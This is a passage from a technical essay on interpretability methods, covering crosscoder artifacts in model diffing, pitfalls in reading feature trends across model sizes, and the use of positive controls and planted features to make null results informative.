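The penalties are equal, and the arrangement without a shared latent leaves one more latent free. If training settles on that arrangement, the chat-only latent will fire on eight texts, and the base model will have the concept on six of them. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in a real crosscoder, each made up of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60% of the pairs, the two latents mostly fired strongly in different contexts. In those cases, the two models seem to have the same direction but use it on different texts.

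### Latent scaling

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues check whether a latent's chat direction helps to explain the base model's activations after all. They find the multiple of the latent that fits a target $y$ best:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \|\beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - y(x)\|^2 = \frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\,\left(d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot y(x)\right)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_x f_j(x)^2}$$

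They calculate $\beta_j$ once with the base model's activations as the target and once with the chat model's, then divide the base value by the chat value. The ratio should be near 0 for a concept found only in the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. They use a ratio because directions in superposition overlap, so even a purely chat-specific latent will explain a little of the base model's activations.

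The same calculation can show whether complete shrinkage or latent decoupling occurred. After complete shrinkage, the concept remains in the base model's reconstruction error, while after latent decoupling, other latents include it in the base model's reconstruction. Using the error as the target gives the error ratio, and using the reconstruction gives the reconstruction ratio. For the error ratio, the reconstruction excludes the latent itself. The two numerical examples therefore give different patterns of ratios.

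| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept found only in the chat model | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage (1.5 in chat, 0.4 in base) | 0.27 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling (base has it on six of eight texts) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Equally strong in both, one shared latent | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cut-offs are fairly lenient, so passing the test doesn't show that the base model has no trace of the concept. In the decoupling example, the reconstruction ratio is the share of the latent's texts on which the base model also has the concept, so a latent could pass even if the base model has the concept on almost half of them. One of their best examples, a latent for questions about the model's own experiences and feelings, has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43.

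### What happened to 3,176 chat-only latents

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with the original (L1) penalty on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Of its 73,728 latents, 3,176 were chat-only. Under latent scaling, 2,132 of these (67%) had a ratio above 0.6. Both ratios were below 0.6 for 982 latents, below 0.4 for 201, and below 0.2 for 13. The cut-offs for a chat-specific latent lie between 0.2 and 0.6, so at most 31% of the chat-only latents could have met them.

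They then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents and puts no penalty on the length of a decoder vector. In the shrinkage example, the base direction would now incur no penalty. In the decoupling example, the arrangement with a shared latent needs 10 activations instead of 16, so training should lead to that arrangement if the dictionary has an unused latent. At a similar L0, the number of chat-only latents fell from 3,176 to 134, and only one of the 134 had a ratio above 0.6. Base-only latents fell from 1,437 to 5. The table gives the corresponding results for all five model pairs, with "false" meaning a ratio above 0.6.

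| Model after further training | L1: apparently new latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently new latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

The errors also appear in a crosscoder that Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained on the same two Gemma models, described in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Of its 16,384 latents, 265 were chat-only. When Minder and colleagues applied latent scaling to this crosscoder, many of the 265 showed shrinkage or decoupling, although some showed neither. The count may be low partly because the training text excluded the special tokens that mark turns in a Gemma conversation.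 Kissane and colleagues left them out because they often break the base model. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on those tokens.

A causal test supports the BatchTopK labels. Minder and colleagues added sets of latents to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own predictions. They tested the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms. Over the first few tokens of an answer, the half with higher relative norms closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with higher relative norms did no better than the other half. But over whole answers, adding every latent closed only 59% of the gap with either crosscoder. Adding the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct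 did slightly better, so much of the difference between the two models was not in the dictionary.

### Differences that BatchTopK misses

Training on medicine or reasoning may have added features even though the table's last two rows show zeros. BatchTopK favours shared latents because it selects latents by their combined contribution to both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 on each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 on a single model. When they chose the active latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents, but also more decoupling and no gain in chat-specific latents.

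Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that this bias hides the changes that matter after narrow training, such as teaching a model one false fact. Those changes are rare and small, so they barely affect the reconstruction error, and shared features take the available places in the dictionary. Their crosscoder reserves most of the dictionary for differences and adds a loss term for predicting the difference between the two models' activations. On ten narrowly trained models, it found latents that changed the trained behaviour when the researchers amplified or suppressed them, while existing crosscoders found none with a comparable effect.

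The latents that crosscoders assign to only one model also tend to be poorly suited to this purpose. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these latents respond to more unrelated things and fire more often than other latents. The quantization model predicts that a small model will mostly lack features for rare things. A crosscoder is likely to miss these features and instead label some frequent, hard-to-interpret latents as exclusive to one model.

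Even a correct chat-specific label is ambiguous. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different texts. In the second case, the base model still has the direction, and a search on other texts might find it.

### Models of different sizes

In all these comparisons, one model came from the other and has the same architecture. Complete shrinkage may be a greater risk when the models differ in size, because smaller models may represent many features more faintly, and the penalty would then make those features look missing. Latent decoupling can also occur, since the penalty depends only on the lengths of the vectors.

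Latent scaling, however, doesn't carry over. It fits the chat direction to the base model's activations, which makes sense only if both models use the same coordinates. A vector with 3,584 entries can't be fitted to activations with 1,536, and even separately trained models of equal width may represent a concept along unrelated directions. The difference between activations that Kassem and colleagues use is undefined for the same reason. A researcher could let the direction vary freely, but the best fit would then be roughly the average activation on the texts where the latent fires, which is non-zero for almost any latent.

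The relative norm is also sensitive to differences in activation scale between the models. Suppose that a large model's activations are five times as long as a small model's, and that both models represent every feature equally well relative to that scale. Each latent's vector will then be five times as long in the large model, giving a relative norm of 0.9, so every latent will count as exclusive to the large model. The loss will also weight the large model more heavily, because the same proportional error there adds 25 times as much squared error.

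Researchers must also decide which activations to pair. A feature that forms a third of the way through a large model may form two-thirds of the way through a small one, and a crosscoder trained on the middle layers would wrongly assign it to the large model alone. If the models split text into tokens differently, "Feynman" may be one token in one model and two in the other, so their activations do not match one to one.

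Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, handled several of these problems in a study of distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. Their student had 1.5 billion parameters and a width of 1,536, and two of its teachers had 7 billion parameters and a width of 3,584. All came from the same family and read the same token sequences. Each crosscoder covered the student before distillation, the student afterwards and one teacher, with 32,768 latents and BatchTopK. The researchers centred each model's activations and scaled them to a total variance of 1. They then measured each model's share of a latent as

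$$s_m = \frac{\|d_m\|_1/\sqrt{n_m}}{\sum_{m'} \|d_{m'}\|_1/\sqrt{n_{m'}}}$$

where $\|d_m\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries and $n_m$ is the model's width. A vector of length one spread evenly over $n$ entries has a sum of $\sqrt{n}$, so the division stops wider models from getting a larger share automatically.

If all three models use a latent equally, each has a share of one third. The two larger teachers had a share above one half in only 42 and 30 latents respectively, about 0.1% of the dictionary, and a teacher of the student's own size had none. On those latents, the student's share averaged 0.19 both before and after distillation, which leaves about 0.62 for the teacher. The student's vectors were about 30% as long as the teacher's, so these latents would not count as absent from the student under Minder and colleagues' cut-off of one fifth. Yu and colleagues'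 examples respond to things like place names, dates of web posts and religious texts, which a model with 1.5 billion parameters very probably represents in some form.

This suggests that the student and its larger teachers share nearly all the features in this dictionary, but it's much weaker evidence about features outside the dictionary. A dictionary of 32,768 latents will contain mostly common concepts, and its loss counted the student twice, so training was less likely to produce latents useful only to the teacher. The crosscoders also explained about 81% of the variance in the original student's activations but only 76% or 77% in the larger teachers'. Any features that only the teachers have could be in the unexplained variance.

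A non-zero vector also doesn't prove that the smaller model has the feature. As Yu and colleagues point out, the shared code can't show which model made a latent fire. Suppose only the large model represents sarcasm. Its activations will make a latent fire on sarcastic texts, and the small model's decoder will learn whatever the small model's activations have in common on those texts, such as a feature for complaints. The latent would then look shared. Yu and colleagues' method for reading each version of the student separately still feeds the teacher's activation to the encoder, so it doesn't settle this question.

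Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. According to Kassem and colleagues, Jiralerspong and Bricken use dedicated latents to isolate large, stable differences between independently trained models. But if a researcher reserves latents for one model and sets their directions in the other to zero, those zeros are part of the design and do not show whether the other model has the feature.

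### Transferring a direction with a linear map

Researchers can also test a particular feature of the large model without training a shared dictionary. They run both models on the same texts and fit a linear map from the small model's activations to the large model's:

$$h^{\text{large}} \approx A\,h^{\text{small}} + c$$

If $\phi$ is the feature's direction in the large model, then

$$\phi \cdot h^{\text{large}} \approx (A^\top \phi) \cdot h^{\text{small}} + \phi \cdot c$$

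so $A^\top \phi$ is a candidate direction to test in the small model. The two widths can differ, and one map gives a candidate for every direction in the large model.

When $A$ minimises the squared error, $A^\top \phi$ is the direction that a linear probe on the small model would learn by least squares with $\phi \cdot h^{\text{large}}$ as its label. Transfer therefore has the same limits as a linear probe. A failed transfer is only weak evidence that the small model lacks the feature, and a successful one still needs to be compared with the result on a randomly initialised copy of the small model.

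A map can have high overall accuracy and still fail to transfer a rare feature. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000 at strength 5, and overlapping features cause variation along $\phi$ with a standard deviation of 0.5. The feature contributes a variance of about $5^2/10{,}000 = 0.0025$, and the overlap contributes $0.25$. A map could therefore explain 99% of the variation along $\phi$ while missing the feature completely. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the large model's latent, rather than the projection onto $\phi$, as the label, and by testing on a sample in which the latent is active about half the time.

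## Reading a trend across model sizes

A difference between a small model and a single larger one can have many explanations. The models may have been trained on different text, the instrument may suit one of them better, or one result may be a fluke. A series of models gives researchers more evidence. In medicine, the claim that a drug causes an effect is more convincing if the effect grows with the dose. A dose-response check applies the same reasoning to features by testing whether the evidence for a feature changes in an orderly way as model size or search effort increases.

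If scores were pure noise, the larger of two models would still score higher half the time. The scores of five models would rise in order of size only once in 120 times, so chance is a poor explanation for a steady trend over five sizes. But the trend could still be caused by something else that changes steadily with size, such as the number of layers or the quality of a dictionary's reconstructions.

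Using only models from one family rules out some of these alternatives. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the Pythia models to study how language models change with size and training. The 16 models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order. Each has 154 released checkpoints from different points in training, so researchers can also treat the amount of training as a dose. However, developers usually train only one model of each size, so a single odd point in a series may still be noise.

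### Planning in the Qwen-3 family

Hanna and Ameisen's detailed study of planning used such a series, Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models completed 458 descriptions like the one of an accountant, 353 of which called for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the researchers scored the two articles separately. Every model got more than 80% of the "a" cases right. The table shows the results for the "an" cases.

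| Parameters | Share of "an" cases correct | Planning latents active on "an" cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | None | Very few |
| 4 and 8 billion | Intermediate, rising with size | Many when the model is right, far fewer when it is wrong |
| 14 billion | Over 80% | Many, whether the model is right or wrong |

The middle row is the most informative. The interventions described earlier, which set planning latents to zero or multiplied them by five, showed that the 4-billion and 8-billion models have a working route from the noun to the article, even though their answers alone might suggest a weaker version of the mechanism or none. The counts in the table suggest that these models fail at least partly because too few planning latents are active.

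The planning latents might have pushed up the score of "an" directly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all other latents fixed. Removing the planning latents now did less harm, and amplifying them hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through later latents, such as ones that promote "an".

Amplification is much less informative about the two smallest models. It multiplies existing activations by five, so an activation of zero stays at zero. If a latent for *accountant* is inactive at the end of the prompt, the experiment can't show what would happen if it were active.

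The smallest models very probably have a feature for accountants. Hanna and Ameisen note that the planning latents seem to represent the word wherever it comes up, not only when the model is about to write it. The smallest models can also often work out the answer. Given the correct article, they produced the intended noun in a fair share of cases. On a second task, with prompts like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", they gave the right number even after the wrong verb, which led to sentences like "there are 1 dog".

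These models do compute the answer itself, though perhaps only after producing the article or verb, so "not computed" is the wrong description. The evidence supports the narrower claim that, on these prompts, the smallest models either don't represent the coming word at the point where it would be useful, or represent it too weakly for the transcoders to detect.

Even this claim depends on the version of the model and the task, so there is no single size at which planning appears in this family. These were chat models, and the base versions did better on "an" at every size from 1.7 billion parameters up. At 1.7 billion, the base version got some cases right and the chat version got none. On the dogs task, the chat models were already perfect at 8 billion parameters. On a similar Spanish task, where the model had to choose between "el" and "la", no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases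 right, and few planning latents were active at any size.

### Whether the transcoders were equally good

Every transcoder in the study had 163,840 latents. Qwen-3 0.6B has vectors of 1,024 entries and Qwen-3 14B has vectors of 5,120, so the smallest model had 160 latents per dimension and the largest had 32. If the transcoders missed features because they had too few latents, they would probably miss more in the largest model, which is the opposite of the trend Hanna and Ameisen found.

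A transcoder can have enough latents and still reconstruct its MLP's output poorly, and the paper does not report reconstruction quality at each model size. The study's diagrams of each computation include a node for every transcoder's error, so the share of influence passing through those nodes on the relevant prompts could show whether the small models' transcoders were missing more. Deeper models also have an advantage in counts of active latents because they have more layers. The 14-billion-parameter model has 40 layers and the smallest has 28, so if every layer had the same number of planning latents, the larger model would have about 1.4 times as many in total.

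Hanna and Ameisen suspected that the transcoders missed some features. On the dogs task, they found latents for the number 1 more often than for higher numbers, and could not tell whether the models lacked features for the higher numbers or the transcoders had missed them.

They also tried a test that can reveal a feature even when the transcoder has no latent for it. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, as English does in "four head of cattle", and the right measure word depends on the noun. In ten Chinese sentences, the transcoders often had no latent for the specific measure word the model was about to write. The researchers replaced the planning latents of one sentence with those of another, and the measure word changed to match in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. When they held the later latents fixed, the effect was about half as large.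 The other half must have passed through later MLPs, which suggests that the models have intermediate features for measure words that the transcoders did not show.

### The same question without a dictionary

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for planning with a simpler method. They wrote questions whose answers take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart", and, for each noun, averaged a model's activations at the last token of its questions. They then added 1.5 times the difference between two averages to the activation at that token. The model's answers shifted towards the other noun, and so did the article, which the model writes before the noun. This happened in all 23 models they tested, which came from four families, including Qwen-3, and had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They conclude that planning is present in smaller models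 than researchers had thought, though it is weaker there.

A difference between averages includes everything that separates the two groups of questions, whether or not a dictionary has a latent for it. It can therefore detect what a transcoder misses, but it is less specific. All the questions about eyes require "an" and all those about hearts require "a", so the difference may partly represent the article instead of the noun. The smallest models in the study were also larger than Qwen-3 0.6B. Still, given this result, a lack of active planning latents is only weak evidence that a model with one or two billion parameters does not plan.

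The two studies disagree more directly about rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found latents for the coming rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line. Replacing them with latents for another rhyme often changed the rhyme in the larger models. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had, so the study found no strong evidence that even the 14-billion-parameter model prepares for its rhymes.

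Maar and colleagues instead took the second lines each model had written, removed the last word, and had the model fill it in again without seeing the first line. In every model, the new word fitted the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have been leading up to that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen say their rule for finding rhyme latents caught only a moderate share of them. Their intervention may therefore have left much of the plan in place.

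### Neurons, null values and truth

Gurnee and colleagues found in 2023 that features change with model size in different ways. They trained probes for more than 100 features on seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and limited each probe to between 1 and 256 neurons. Some features, such as programming languages and facts about people, needed fewer neurons in larger models, and some had their own neuron only in models above a certain size. Parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. A few simple properties of the text needed fewer neurons in the smallest models. One possible reason is that features split in larger models. A small model might have a single neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

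A search for single neurons would therefore give misleading trends in both directions. The feature for capitals would seem to disappear as models grow. Other features would seem to appear, although a smaller model might have spread them over several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each responded to "social security" and also to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from other text.

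A small effect can also be mistaken for a missing feature. Removing one neuron for French raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model probably has many other neurons that help with French, but anyone who counted only effects above 1% would conclude that it had lost its French feature.

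In 2025, dmodel, a group that applies interpretability to code, studied whether models keep track of which values in a program can be null, meaning empty. For example, a function that looks up a customer may return nothing if the customer doesn't exist, and code that doesn't allow for this can crash. The group tested models of several sizes, at several stages of training, on 15 programs, and trained probes to read nullability from their activations. It reports that models develop an internal concept of nullability as they grow and as they train for longer. Varying training as well as size strengthens the result, because further training doesn't change a model's width or number of layers, so a trend over training can't come from probes working better on wider models.

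The models in that study learned to handle null values within a small part of a program before they learned to track them across a whole program. So whether a small model "has" nullability depends on which programs a researcher chooses. With only 15 programs, each one changes the score by almost 7 percentage points, and a model that passes 10 would not differ significantly from one that passes 13.

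Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and reported that a general linear direction separating true from false statements emerges as models get larger. Even the smallest of these models has 100 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M, so the study is weak evidence about models that small. Part of the evidence came from plotting activations along the two directions in which they vary most. If truth accounted for only 2% of the variation in a small model, such a plot could show no separation between true and false statements, while a probe trained on labelled statements might still tell them apart.

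### Trends that come from the instrument

A trend can be orderly and significant but still false if the search works better on models of some sizes than others. The threshold rule from Claude 3 Sonnet implies that rare concepts can seem to emerge with scale when dictionaries grow in proportion to a model's width. Giving every model a dictionary of the same size causes a different problem.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes dictionaries of 16,384 latents, with 20 active per token, for ten models ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Each latent has a learned coefficient for how long its activity carries over from one token to the next. The median coefficient generally rose with model size, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across all ten models and 0.89 among the seven Pythia models. The paper suggests that larger models have more capacity to follow long contexts,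 but leaves this untested. Alternatively, a larger model may have more features to represent with the same 16,384 latents, and training may then favour features that stay active over many tokens because they reduce the error on more tokens. Repeating the comparison with larger dictionaries would help distinguish these explanations.

A trend across model sizes can appear because some dictionaries reconstruct activations better than others, even when every dictionary has enough latents. If a small model's dictionary explains 70% of the variance in its activations and a large model's explains 85%, the unexplained share is twice as large in the small model. Researchers can adjust the dictionaries until they explain the same share of variance, preferably measured on text that contains the concept.

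Testing every model at the same layer or token can also produce a misleading trend. Anthropic researchers had found rhyme plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break between the two lines of a couplet. When Maar and colleagues intervened at the line break, the effect was pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Intervening at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Someone who tested only the line break would have concluded that most of the models, including all the smallest, had no rhyme plan.

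Bolik and colleagues found a similar pattern across layers in Gemma 3 270M. In up to about 60% of cases where an adjective made a latent stop firing on a noun in a middle layer, the latent had been active in an earlier layer, so a search of only the later layer would have missed it.

Searching every layer avoids this problem but gives larger models more chances of a false positive. Pythia-70M has 6 layers and Pythia-6.9B has 32. If each layer independently has a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 26% in the small model and 81% in the large one. A feature that neither model has would then often seem to emerge with scale. The researcher can prevent this by setting a stricter threshold for deeper models, or by choosing the best layer on one set of texts and testing it on another.

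### Pass marks

A pass mark can make a gradual change look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score them. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If three models of increasing size get each token right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, they get the whole answer right 0.1%, 3% and 35% of the time. The first two models seem unable to do the task, although the second is much closer to succeeding.

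The choice between "a" and "an" also has a threshold, because the model writes whichever is more likely. Suppose that, without planning, the log-odds favour "a" by 3, and that planning adds 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 in favour of "an" in four models of increasing size. The probability of "an" is then 8%, 18%, 38% and 62%. It rises steadily, but the first three models always write "a". Hanna and Ameisen's measurements of how the interventions changed the probability of the correct article are therefore more informative about the smaller models than those models' scores.

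Averaging over many features can also hide real jumps, as it did with the loss in Michaud and colleagues' artificial task. Researchers can see the trend more clearly by using a continuous measure of one feature on the texts where that feature matters.

A strict score can also stay at zero for reasons unrelated to the feature. *Same size, different mind*, a post on bamdad's personal blog, reports an experiment on whether models can identify a concept that the experimenter has injected into their activations. Six Qwen2.5 chat models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, never did so in 216 trials each. The smallest gave a coherent answer in only 0.5% of trials, so its zero shows almost nothing about whether it could detect the concept. The largest was coherent in 94% of trials and said in 47% of them that it noticed an injected thought, although it never identified the right one. This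 looser measure did not rise steadily with size, falling from 31% at 7 billion parameters to 2% at 14 billion. A coding model of the largest size did identify some concepts, so the chat models' zeros may have more to do with their later training than with their size. These are one blogger's results and need replication, but they show why a flat line of zeros needs a check that the test could have detected the feature.

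### Varying effort as well as size

When researchers compare models of different sizes, the quality of the search often varies along with the model. To separate the two effects, they can first search harder in the same model, then run the same search on models of different sizes. Searching harder can mean using a larger dictionary, more training text, more labelled examples for a probe, or more layers and prompts.

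The table gives an invented example with two features, A and B, that seem to be missing from a small model. Researchers train 20 dictionaries of each size on each model, with different random starting weights, and count how many contain a suitable latent. They also search the small model for a positive control, which is a feature about as rare as A and B that they know the model has.

| Latents per dictionary | A, small model | A, large model | B, small model | B, large model | Control, small model |
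|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| 64,000 | 3 | 13 | 0 | 14 | 12 |
| 256,000 | 9 | 18 | 0 | 19 | 18 |

With dictionaries of 16,000 latents, both features seem to emerge as models get larger. With larger dictionaries, feature A turns up more and more often in the small model, so it was probably there all along. Feature B never turns up there, even though the largest dictionaries find the control 18 times out of 20. This suggests that the small model lacks feature B, at least as a single direction that these dictionaries could learn.

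The dictionaries may all miss B for the same reason, so it is safer to count the 20 searches as one. With a detection rate of 0.9, taken from the control, and a false positive rate of 0.05, a null result lowers the probability that the small model represents B from 0.5 to about 0.10. That is fairly strong evidence, but only if B is as easy to detect as the control. If the small model represents B more faintly, or along a curve instead of a line, the true detection rate could be much lower.

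A rise like the one for A also needs checking, because a larger dictionary contains more latents that could match a concept by chance. The number of matches might therefore increase even if the feature is absent. Researchers can run the same search for a made-up concept, or on a copy of the model with random weights. If matches increase just as fast in those searches, the rise is not evidence for A.

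A real feature doesn't always turn up more often in larger dictionaries, since these may replace a general latent with latents for combinations like "blue square". If detections rise and then fall as dictionaries grow, the earlier detections should therefore still count.

For probes, the number of training examples can serve as the measure of effort. If a probe's accuracy stays at 50% as that number rises from 200 to 20,000, while a probe for a comparable known feature improves, that is much stronger evidence of absence than a single score near chance. Gurnee and colleagues varied effort as well as model size by using probes with different numbers of neurons for each feature on every model. They tested only linear combinations of neurons within one layer.

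Few public collections of dictionaries support the whole check. Gemma Scope 2 comes closest, with dictionaries of several sizes for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Bolik and colleagues have compared models across that range. But Google trained the Gemma 3 models on different amounts of text, so a small model may lack a feature because of its training data rather than its size. The Qwen-3 transcoders cover five model sizes but have only one dictionary size for each, so researchers cannot vary the effort for a given model. Pythia has the best-controlled models, but researchers would have to train many of the dictionaries themselves.

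To check the planning result, researchers could start by training several more transcoders, with different sizes and starting weights, for each of the two smallest Qwen-3 models. This would take far less computing power than doing the same for the 14-billion-parameter model. If planning latents for "an" words then appeared in the smallest models, part of the published trend would have come from the transcoders.

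## Checks that make a null result informative

The argument that feature B was absent in the last example depended on a positive control that the largest dictionaries found in 18 of 20 searches. That detection rate applies only to the control, and another feature could be much harder to find. To estimate the rate for a new target, researchers need a set of controls that resemble it.

### Choosing positive controls

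If a search finds 14 of 20 controls, the estimated detection rate is 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.88. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 0.9, a search would have to find 29 controls out of 29, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05.

Evidence that a control feature is present must come from a different kind of method than the search being tested. If researchers pick controls from features that earlier dictionaries found, a similar dictionary will find most of them again, and the measured detection rate will be too high. Templeton and colleagues avoided this with the London boroughs by using Claude 3 Sonnet's answers to establish that it had the information. When the search uses a dictionary, a probe that beats its baselines can also supply the evidence. Choosing controls by either the model's answers or a probe can make the measured rate too low, because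 a model may have the information without a single direction for it.

Controls should match the target in at least three ways:

- Frequency matters because dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts. Suppose a search finds all 10 of the common controls and 2 of the 10 rare ones. The overall rate is 0.6, but for a rare target the relevant rate is 0.2.
- A latent for one word may be easier to learn and recognise than a latent for sarcasm, so a set of controls made up of place names is a poor guide to abstract targets.
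- The controls and the target should be available at the same layer. A feature that the model computes in layer 10 can't show how well a search of layer 3 works.

All of these checks must be run in the small model, because finding the controls in a larger model shows only that the method works there.

### Planting a feature

Researchers can also make their own controls by adding a random unit vector $v$, scaled by a strength $s$, to the activations on a chosen share of tokens. They then train a dictionary on the altered activations and check whether any latent matches $v$. By adding many such vectors with different strengths and frequencies, they can measure how the detection rate depends on both.

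The strength of the evidence a null result provides against a feature depends on how often the search finds planted features of the same strength. Suppose a search finds 95% of features planted at strength 2 and 20% of those planted at strength 0.5. If it then fails to find the target, that is strong evidence against a feature of strength 2 and very little evidence against one of strength 0.5.

A planted feature is probably easier to find than a real one of the same strength. It lies along exactly one direction, and unless researchers tie it to particular texts, it is independent of everything else in the activations. Real features co-occur, which causes absorption and mixed latents. The detection rate for planted features is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the rate for real ones.

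### Board games

Models trained on board games have natural controls, because the rules determine the state of the board after every move. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used the Othello network of Li and colleagues and a chess model with the same architecture, trained on 16 million human games. They listed every combination of piece and square, such as "a white knight on f3", which gave 768 properties for chess and 128 for Othello. They used only positions with white to move, to avoid confusing "black" with "mine".

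They trained more than 500 dictionaries for each game and scored them in two ways. Coverage is the F1 score of the single latent that best detects each property, averaged over all properties. Reconstruction measures how well the whole board can be recovered from all the latents that indicate some property with at least 95% precision. The table gives the best scores.

| Score | Dictionary, random weights | Dictionary, trained model | Linear probe |
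|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The probes show that nearly all the properties were available in linear form. A search for one good latent per property would still have missed many of them, while a search that combined latents would have recovered most of the board. The detection rate therefore belongs to the search rule as much as to the dictionary. (A coverage of 0.48 isn't itself a detection rate, since it could mean that half the properties have an excellent latent or that all of them have a mediocre one.)

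Karvonen and colleagues also found that dictionaries with 8,192 latents did better on both scores than those with 4,096. The usual measures of reconstruction error and sparsity showed no difference between the two sizes, so they would have been a poor substitute for controls.

### Artificial activations

With artificial activations, researchers know every feature and how often it occurs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four popular dictionary designs on activations built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each dictionary exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0.

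When all the features were equally frequent, a TopK dictionary, which fixes the number of active latents on every input, recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which fixes only the average, recovered 3 of the 3,200. In a more realistic version, frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of these features, and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all among the most frequent. Yet every design explained about 71% of the variance. At a detection rate of 8%, a null result lowers the probability that a feature is present only from 0.5 to about 0.48, even if the search never gives a false alarm.

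Other artificial tests have given much better results. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a set of 16,384 features with correlations and with hierarchies in which, for example, a "dog" feature could be active only when the "animal" feature was. When the latents of the best dictionaries were used to detect their closest features, their average F1 score was about 0.88. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a different training algorithm recovered nearly all of 4,096 features.

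Crowding may be part of the explanation. By the earlier estimate for strong superposition, the noise along a feature's direction is about $\sqrt{k/m}$ times the strength of a typical feature, where $k$ features are active at once in $m$ dimensions.

| Test | Dimensions | Active at once | Estimated noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 100 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.1% or 99.9% recovered, depending on the design |
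| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 | 34 | 0.21 | Average F1 of 0.88 for the best design |
| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* | 128 | 3 | 0.15 | Nearly all recovered |

This fits with *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which finds that autoencoders generally fail to recover every feature unless the features are extremely sparse. But TopK's near-perfect result in the most crowded test shows that recovery also depends on the training method.

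The scores in the last column also measure different things. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso averaged over latents, and their dictionaries had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. At least three quarters of the features therefore had no latent of their own, which the 0.88 does not reflect. Even on the 4,096 most frequent features, linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged an F1 of 0.974, better than the dictionaries.

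None of these recovery rates can be applied directly to a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a best case because every feature in it is a direction, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how many features to include or how correlated to make them. These tests are more useful for rejecting a method. If a dictionary design misses 90% of the features in a setting built to suit it, a null result from that design needs strong support from controls in the real model.

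### Why benchmark scores are not detection rates

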